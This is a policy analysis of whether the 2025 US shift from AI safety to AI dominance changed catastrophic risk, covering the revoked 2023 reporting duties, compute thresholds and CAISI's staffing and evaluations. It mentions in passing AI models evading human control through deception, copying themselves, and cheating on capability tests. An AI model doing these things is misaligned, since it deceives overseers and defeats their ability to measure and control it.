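# Did the 2025 government turn toward AI opportunity change the trajectory of catastrophic AI risk?

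## What was the 2025 turn, and how could it change catastrophic risk?

During 2025 the United States government shifted the emphasis of its artificial intelligence (AI) policy from preventing harm toward growth, adoption and national competitiveness. The United Kingdom and the European Union moved some way in the same direction. This opportunity turn set off a dispute about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, enormous economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. Some observers think the turn made such a catastrophe more likely. Others think it made little difference to the danger, and the US administration and its allies argue that their approach makes the country safer. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them, known as frontier developers.

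### From the 2023 order to the AI Action Plan

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It opens with the premise that AI holds potential "for both promise and peril". Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Much of this work was study and guidance, but one provision required the companies building the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

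President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with other Biden-era measures, nearly 80 in all. Its opening reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate rules, and it mentions AI only in the title of the 2023 order.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025). Trump declared it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. He also told them to review all agency actions under the 2023 order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered this policy. He gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda that set rules for AI within the federal government. The two-page order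 does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

Vice President Vance expressed the new attitude at a summit in Paris that February: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Axios' *Trump's first 100 days of tech and AI policy* (2025) treated his speech as the start of a new era. On 14 February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, nonetheless promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The same month, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for AI harms because of a lack of agreement, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The Commission later proposed delaying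 parts of the EU's AI Act. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* discusses this retreat alongside the American one.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated long extracts from it in *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan begins from the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure (data centres and the energy to run them), and international diplomacy and security. The administration proposed to repeal federal rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, and encourage open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Abroad, it wanted to sell American chips, models and software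 to allies while enforcing export controls on advanced chips more strictly.

The plan's full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers catastrophic risk more than the speeches might suggest. It warns that frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns testing for those dangers, in partnership with developers, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. It would also require federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan backs research on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to explain why models behave as they do. The Institute for Law & AI judged this research useful for frontier AI security. Whitford (2025), in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between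 Trump, Biden*, saw "a certain continuity" with Biden's policy on studying and testing advanced models. However, the plan's measures were recommendations to agencies, and recommending tests is weaker than requiring developers to hand over test results.

### What it would mean to change the trajectory

The turn's effect on the trajectory of catastrophic risk is the difference it made to cumulative risk, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens over some stretch of years. Estimating that difference requires a counterfactual in which the turn didn't happen but everything else that was going to happen still did, including models growing more capable, companies competing and states passing laws. The simplest counterfactual is that the 2023 order continued, perhaps with additions. Strict federal licensing for AI models is the wrong baseline because Congress had passed no such law. Comparing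 2026 with 2024 doesn't measure the turn's effect either, since risk could have risen steeply between those years under either policy.

A made-up example shows how hard it would be to observe the turn's effect on risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% without the turn and 1.2% with it. The ten-year risk is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, without the turn and 1 − 0.988^10, or 11.4%, with it. This difference of 1.8 percentage points means that about 18 more in every thousand such decades would include a catastrophe.

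A difference of 18 in a thousand is large for harm on this scale, but a short record of events could not reveal it. A yearly risk of 1.0% gives a 98.0% chance of two years without catastrophe, and a yearly risk of 1.2% gives 97.6%. The absence of an AI catastrophe since January 2025 is therefore almost equally likely at either rate and is very weak evidence about which is right. At these rates, the turn would cause roughly one extra catastrophe every 500 years, so evidence about its effect has to come from something other than a count of disasters.

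How long the effect lasts also matters. If the yearly risk stood at 1.2% for two years and then fell back to 1.0%, the ten-year risk would be 9.9%, only slightly higher than if it had stayed at 1.0% throughout. This is relevant to the turn because the administration partly returned to oversight in 2026. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that CAISI had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. But some effects of a short lapse outlast the policy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a rival that has sped up in response may not slow down again.

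### Routes from policy to risk

The 2025 turn could change the chance of catastrophe only by changing what developers, officials, rivals or would-be attackers do, since a speech or an executive order harms no one directly. It could plausibly do so in seven ways.

The turn could change risk most directly through oversight. Officials who see a company's test results before a release can spot a danger that the company missed or played down, and can press it to delay the release. It is hard to say how much this improved safety before 2025, because the public knows little about how those confidential exchanges worked, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) observed.

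Government capacity differs from legal power. An agency needs skilled testers to make much use of the reports it receives, and with them it can examine models by agreement with developers even when no rule requires it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* warned in January 2025 that simply eliminating the AI Safety Institute "would create a vacuum". The administration kept the institute but renamed it, which leaves open how much it could still do.

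Companies could change their behaviour even if no rules change. Most frontier developers test their models under safety frameworks, which are policies they write for themselves about which dangerous capabilities to look for and what to do if they find them. If developers have these frameworks partly to avoid regulation, they have less reason to keep them once a government has ruled out regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a Cambridge research institute on the risks of emerging technologies, told the news site Context in February 2025 that he feared this. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a non-profit, instead expected customers to come to value safety in a product, whatever governments did.

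The Action Plan could speed up AI development because it aimed to get data centres and power supplies built faster. More computing power sooner could bring dangerous capabilities forward and leave less time to learn how to control them. It could also bring defences forward, as the administration argued for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Rivalry with China compounds the effect of a faster pace. If American and Chinese developers each believe that the other will not wait, each has a reason to cut testing short, and talk of a race for dominance makes that belief easier to hold. Export policy also affects this rivalry, because the American lead would narrow if China had a larger supply of advanced chips and widen if it had a smaller one.

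Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who will remove its safeguards. Government encouragement of open weights could therefore raise the risk of misuse, but only to the extent that it leads to releases that give attackers new capabilities. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS annotators, wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were already ahead of American ones in capability and use. An American model that only catches up with them adds less to what attackers can already do.

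The last route is international coordination. Governments that share test methods and warnings may catch a danger that one of them would miss, and a country loses less by holding back when others have agreed to the same limits. The US and the UK declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the US administration pledged in its Action Plan to argue against "burdensome regulations" in international bodies.

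These routes overlap. A company might shorten its testing because it fears a Chinese competitor, while no official is asking to see the results. That case falls under company behaviour, rivalry and oversight, so an analyst who adds up the seven effects separately will count it three times. The effects can also work against each other.

### Who holds which view

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which keeps the Doomsday Clock, is a prominent holder of the higher-risk view. Its Science and Security Board wrote in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that the revocation of the 2023 order reflected "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". The board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight that January, but the four seconds are not a measure of AI policy. Most of the statement is about nuclear weapons, climate and biology, only one sentence covers the revocation,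 and the board set no threshold for what would count as an AI catastrophe.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) makes a fuller argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accuses policymakers of convincing themselves that "the way to make AI safe is to make it unsafe". He argues that each power fears another will dominate, so each removes the safeguards that might slow it down. Abiri dates this thinking to 2022 and finds it worldwide. If he is right, some of the damage came before the turn and would have continued without it, so his argument supports the higher-risk view less strongly than it first appears to.

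The view that the turn changed little starts from the claim that there was little to undo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after Executive Order 14179, held that repealing Biden's 2023 order "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks it set them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, similarly told the Associated Press that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". Even the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, which firmly opposes deregulation, concedes that the order's impact was limited.

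These statements have two weaknesses as evidence about catastrophe. First, the repeal left finished reports in place but ended a continuing duty to share test results. Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025) reported the day after the repeal that agencies had already carried out much of the order, but that the reporting requirement was gone. Second, Givens and CFR were discussing the revocation, and CFR added that the practical effect of Trump's own order might not be clear until the 180-day review was over. Applying their remarks to the whole turn, or to the chance of mass death, takes further argument that neither of them supplied.

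Those who think the turn lowered the danger make two arguments. The first is that America is safer if it leads in AI. Marco Rubio, then secretary of state and acting national security adviser, said in the White House (2025) announcement of the Action Plan that America must remain "the dominant force" in AI to protect its economic and national security. The Action Plan says more specifically that because American models lead, the risks they present are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have, and the leading country can study those risks early. The second argument is that it is too soon for broad regulation. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* that "regulating AI as a category is premature", though he favoured some basic monitoring. The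 foundation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* says the plan would mitigate risks by investing in information sharing, oversight and research instead of "sweeping, reactive regulation".

The argument from leadership holds only if three things are true. The turn must have lengthened the American lead, or at least kept it from shrinking. American developers must use the lead to be careful rather than simply to go faster. And the main danger must come from AI in hostile hands, because a lead does not protect against an American model that escapes its developer's control. The argument from timing requires less. A rule that fixes the wrong tests in place could do harm, and a government that waits can write a better one, provided it does so before the rule is needed. Hammond's position is also closer to Biden's testing policy than the slogans of 2025 suggest, since a reporting duty provides monitoring.

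### Policy, behaviour and risk

Much of this disagreement persists because people are answering different questions. Official documents show that policy changed, since the 2023 order is no longer in force and the stated aim is now "global AI dominance." It is less clear what kind of change this was. Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for a time under Biden, disputes the word "deregulation." In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) describes Trump's approach as among the most interventionist in a generation, and her leading example is his move in late 2025 to override state AI laws.

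The documents don't show whether companies and officials changed their behaviour. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance, and Context listed this among companies' responses to the new US policy. It may have been a response, but Google may equally have been planning the change already for its own reasons, and the order of events doesn't show which.

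It is even harder to tell whether risk changed, because risk does not always follow developers' behaviour. If a developer dropped a test that never caught anything, the world would be no more dangerous. Another developer might keep all its procedures while its models become too capable for them, so that the same behaviour carries more risk each year. Givens could therefore be right that the agencies had finished their work, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists right that revoking the order was dangerous. The first claim is about tasks and the second is about where a change of priorities might lead, so evidence for one does not refute the other.

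## What did revoking the 2023 US executive order remove?

Revoking the 2023 order ended the only federal requirement aimed specifically at frontier developers, that they report to the government on their models. Biden had never created a power to stop a dangerous release, so the revocation didn't remove one. Its effect on catastrophic risk therefore depends on what officials would have learned from the reports and what they would have done in response.

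### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty came from section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Secretary also had to require reports from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, which is a set of linked machines that can train a model together.

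The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. The definition covered both misuse and loss of control, which makes it closely relevant to catastrophic risk.

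Officials can't measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so Biden set interim compute thresholds. Developers had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genes and proteins. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

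That capacity corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard chip for training large models in 2024. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the threshold for models. At 40% of the maximum, a plausible rate for a real training run, a company that owned a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month.

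Developers had to describe their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held each model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which deliberately try to make a model do harm, and any steps they took in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

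Section 4.2 did not let the government delay or block a release. Developers did not need approval or have to wait for officials to read their reports. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company had to share results only from tests it had conducted, so if it had run no tests on biological weapons, it had no results to share about them. Officials who saw an alarming result could have asked the company to wait, but the company could have refused.

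### A survey and an unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys industries important to defence, was responsible for collecting the reports. It sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

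Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that had reported once but had nothing further to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

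The Bureau also proposed raising the link-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. The second change would have included clusters spread over several sites. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The burden on industry was therefore a weak argument against the rule, at least for the number of firms the Bureau expected.

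The Bureau never put the rule into force. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the order three months later. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage". AGORA's policy archive entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the Bureau's survey regulations, but those regulations still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition.

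It is less certain whether the Bureau formally withdrew the proposal. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists several rules that the department withdrew from its 2026 agenda, but not this one. It covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence that the Bureau kept the proposal. The proposal cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority, so the Bureau would have to rewrite at least that part to revive it.

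When Trump took office, the Bureau had completed one survey under section 4.2, but not the monitoring system meant to follow it. The survey was almost a year old and was the only collection the Bureau had described in public. The revocation ended plans for that system, which would probably have started within a few months under a president who wanted it. It is therefore an overstatement to say that the revocation shut down federal monitoring of frontier AI, but people who say that agencies had already finished the order's work are wrong about section 4.2.

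### Did any model reach the threshold?

A common argument for the little-change view is that the duty had no practical effect because no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The Bureau gave this some support in September 2024, when it wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

For general-purpose models this was a fair description of 2024, but it was out of date within a month of the revocation. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that each took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about five times the threshold. It infers these figures from outside evidence such as the size of xAI's cluster, so they could be off by a good deal, but they would have to be about five times too high for the models to fall below the threshold. For biological models the claim was wrong even earlier. The start-up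 EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that it used about 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3, ten times the lower threshold.

The argument also omits the duty to report planned and ongoing training. A cluster with twice the threshold capacity, running at 40% of its maximum, would need about 72 days to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 four weeks after the revocation, so it almost certainly did much of the training while the order was in force. It is not public whether xAI told the Bureau, because the law keeps survey answers confidential.

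Grok-3 is also a useful test of how the quarterly system would have worked. If the rule had taken effect just before the notification date of 15 January 2025, xAI would have had to disclose training planned up to 15 July, which would have covered any remaining work on Grok-3 and probably most of the work on Grok 4. If the Bureau had sent its detailed questions on 15 January, xAI's answers would have been due on 14 February, three days before it released Grok-3. If the rule had taken effect earlier, the questions would have arrived while the model was still in training and the final safety tests did not yet exist. The system was well suited to warning officials that a large model was coming, but much less reliable for getting them test results before the launch.

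A separate objection is to using compute at all. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticized the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Developers keep getting the same ability from less training, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year, while a model above it may have no dangerous skills. Biden anticipated some of this and told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. It is unclear whether the department would have kept up, and the Bureau's September 2024 proposal left the main figure at 10^26.

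### Was the duty lawful?

Biden based the order's testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised the use of a defence law for an order driven by worries about broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses. The underlying objection is that a president should not use a law about military supply to regulate a civilian technology that Congress has not chosen to regulate.

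When the Bureau proposed the rule, it based the government's case on the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and expressly covers studies of what American industry can do. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Bureau argued that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill, and how well they would withstand attack. It said the government also had to prepare defence manufacturers for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

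The Mercatus Center's complaint about purpose is weaker against section 4.2 than against the order as a whole. The required reports concerned weapons, cyberattacks, theft and self-copying models, which are recognisably defence matters, though critics could point out that the Bureau's definition of red-teaming also mentions discriminatory outputs. A better objection is that the reporting was open-ended. A study of an industry normally ends, but the Bureau wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company stayed above the threshold. The Bureau answered that AI was changing so fast that it needed an "ongoing assessment". That is a sensible reason for wanting the reports, but it does not prove that Congress authorised them.

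The revocation came before any court had ruled on this. If the 2023 order had continued, a company might have sued and won, so the expected loss from the revocation is somewhat smaller.

The reporting duty also fitted the administration's own goals better than its rescission suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would use the information partly to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models. In its announcement, the Bureau presented the rule as a way to foster innovation while guarding against abuse.

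### What ended and what survived

Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel everything agencies have done under it. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that attention would turn to how the new administration handled particular projects. Even after Trump ordered a review of those projects on 23 January, National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* noted that the full effect was still unclear.

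| Part of the 2023 order, or work connected with it | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on frontier models and large clusters | Ended | The Bureau never completed the quarterly rule |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers' training runs | Ended | The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it |
| Office of Management and Budget memos on how agencies use and buy AI | Replaced | The office issued two new memos in April 2025 |
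| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure software | Survived | It was voluntary and remained available |
| The AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements | Survived | The institute became CAISI and went on testing models by agreement |
| The power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act | Survived | Congress had granted it, so the revocation did not affect it |

The little-noticed cloud provision addressed a danger that the rest of section 4.2 did not. It would have required American cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify that customer. Biden based this requirement on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act. Trump dropped the requirement but told Congress in *House Document 119-28* that the underlying national emergency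 over malicious cyber activity remained in effect.

The April 2025 replacement memos kept much of Biden's policy on how agencies use AI. His budget office had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to take minimum precautions with AI that could affect people's safety or rights. The new memos kept the chief AI officers and still required testing before use for what they called "high-impact" AI, but put more emphasis on speed and on buying American products. The memos govern matters such as how a benefits office uses software, and have little bearing on whether a developer trains a model that can help make a pathogen.

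NIST's guidance is more relevant, because it was meant to standardise the red-team tests that companies reported. After the revocation, NIST could still publish it and developers could still use it, but no federal rule now required them to disclose the results of tests based on it. The testing agreements that the AI Safety Institute had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 did not depend on section 4.2 either. They gave the institute access to new models before release, which is more than a written report would have given it, but only with the companies' consent.

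The government kept its power to require survey responses, which matters most for judging the revocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security still cites the Defense Production Act when it requires companies in other industries to answer its surveys. In its 2025 *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the bureau asked to extend the general clearance it had planned to use for the AI reports. The request covers 28,000 respondents at 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours, and the AI reports would have added less than 2% to that. The administration could therefore have surveyed frontier developers at any time without a new law. Trump removed the instruction to survey them, which he or a successor could reissue.

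His administration has since moved partway back toward federal oversight. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). In June 2026 he signed an order on advanced models that includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order expands government oversight of these models for national security, but the oversight is voluntary and requires no licensing.

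### What officials could no longer learn

The loss was smallest for test results, because leading developers publish many of them and the institute could test models directly from companies that had signed agreements. But Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such testing only in 2026. So for more than a year after the revocation, some of the most important developers had neither a federal duty to report test results nor a testing agreement with the institute. State reporting laws later filled part of this gap.

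Information about clusters is also fairly easy to replace. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, so researchers can estimate its size from public records and satellite images. They are less able to tell what its owner is training there.

Officials probably lost the most information about planned training runs and the security of model weights, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. Six months' notice of an unusually large run would have given the government time to prepare tests, arrange for staff with the right clearances and warn the operators of critical infrastructure. A report on weight security could have shown that a company was about to train a model worth stealing but couldn't protect it. Theft is a serious catastrophic risk because a thief can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't get the weights back.

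The reports would have reduced risk only if someone acted on them. The Act forbids officials to publish what companies tell them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outside researchers could not have checked the reports and the public could not have put pressure on a careless company. The Bureau could ask more questions but could not order better security. An administration that regarded safety concerns as "hand-wringing" might have received the reports and done nothing, in which case keeping section 4.2 while changing the rest of the policy would have made almost no difference.

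A more attentive government would have found the reports modestly useful in 2025 and considerably more useful by 2026. In 2024 they would have dealt mostly with plans, since almost no general-purpose model in use was above the threshold. By 2026 they would have covered finished models several times larger than the threshold, and officials could have compared each new report with earlier ones. The June 2026 order is some evidence that this information was useful, since the administration that had cancelled the reporting duty was by then asking developers for early access. A voluntary arrangement can produce the same information from a cooperative company, but it is least likely to do so from a company with weak security or worrying test results, which officials would most need to hear from.

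## Did the US government lose capacity to detect and respond to AI dangers?

A government can recognise and contain an AI danger only if it has already built up the capacity to do so: trained people, working relationships with developers, computers for running tests, data from earlier tests, and rehearsed plans. This capacity shrinks if nobody maintains it. Testers leave for better-paid jobs, contacts at the companies move on, and a test that was hard for last year's models measures little about this year's. Officials can cut this capacity in a week but need years to restore it, so the harm from a cut may come after they have reversed the policy.

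Suppose an office of 100 people loses 40 of them, then hires 20 at the end of each year until it has 100 people again after two years. If each recruit does half the work of an experienced colleague for the first two years, the office has the equivalent of 60 experienced people in the first year, 70 in the second, 80 in the third and 90 in the fourth, and returns to full strength only in the fifth. The lost work totals 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 person-years, or a year of the original office's output. This assumes that nobody else leaves and that the recruits are as able as the people they replace.

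### Staff, money and directors

In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute seemed about to lose much of its staff. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its employees were probably still on probation and easy to dismiss. Lawfare reported that Trump planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency, and warned that this endangered a federal hiring drive that had brought in 250 AI specialists by October 2024. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so the plan would have removed about one in seven. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted" while staff were still waiting to hear whether they had lost their jobs.

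The dismissals were much smaller than the February warnings had forecast. In early March Axios (2025) reported that NIST had let go 73 probationary staff, about 2% of its workforce. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff. That figure leaves out people who resigned. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, mentions departures from CAISI but gives no number. Still, the February warnings were forecasts, so they are poor evidence that the institute collapsed. By December 2025 it was looking for federal hires and guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

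CAISI's budget is small, but the turn toward AI opportunity did not shrink it. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. According to the same article, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. AP compares the UK budget with the $10 million alone and gets a ratio of eight to one. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

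The turn may have affected how fast CAISI could grow, possibly for the better. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The House science committee had already voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year and a basis in law, though committee approval alone does not provide the money. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. This support is good evidence that presenting the institute as a body for security and competitiveness won it supporters who would not have defended a "safety" institute.

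CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. The only reason quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) is that the department wanted to go in another direction. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall took the job instead and resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) identifies NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head. In November AP found that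 CAISI still had no permanent director.

This turnover probably matters more at CAISI than at an agency with legal powers, because developers give CAISI their unreleased models by choice. They need some confidence that the person who negotiates the terms will still be there when the tests finish.

### What CAISI tests and publishes

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: two on spreading American AI at home and abroad, one on tracking competition with China, and two on security. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks,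 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Loss of human control is not among those examples, although the 2023 order covered it. The list is not exhaustive, and CAISI has done some related work. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers how AI models cheat on tests of how well they carry out tasks, which makes it harder to find out whether a model is under control. But testers who look only for demonstrable risks will start late on a danger that no model has yet shown.

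The change of remit is easiest to see in the evaluations that the institute has published.

| Date | Model | Developer | When testing took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US | Before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Before release |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | After release |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | After release |
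| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, China | After release |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | After release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | After release, before the planned release of the weights |

Before the turn, the institute published tests of American models that were not yet public. Since then it has mostly published tests of Chinese models already released. The Action Plan directed CAISI to do this, as NIST noted when it released the first DeepSeek study. The reports still include American models for comparison. The first study compared four of them with three from DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks, some of which CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

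The later reports suggest that CAISI kept its technical skill. After testing DeepSeek V4, NIST estimated that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was as skilled at cyberattacks as an American model released about four months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July, which would make the model impossible to recall. Before that happened, on 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. An agency that had lost its testers could hardly have done this within a week.

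In June 2026, however, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out that month's order on advanced models. CAISI kept testing models inside the government, the Journal reported. Republican Senator Ted Budd raised the reported halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November AP wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but the halt was incomplete, since NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July.

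Both of those reports concern Chinese models, so the public still learns something from CAISI about foreign competitors but little about whether American developers' claims about the safety of their own models are true. There is a good reason for secrecy when a report would show attackers where to look, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from correcting CAISI's methods and gives hospital and power grid operators less warning.

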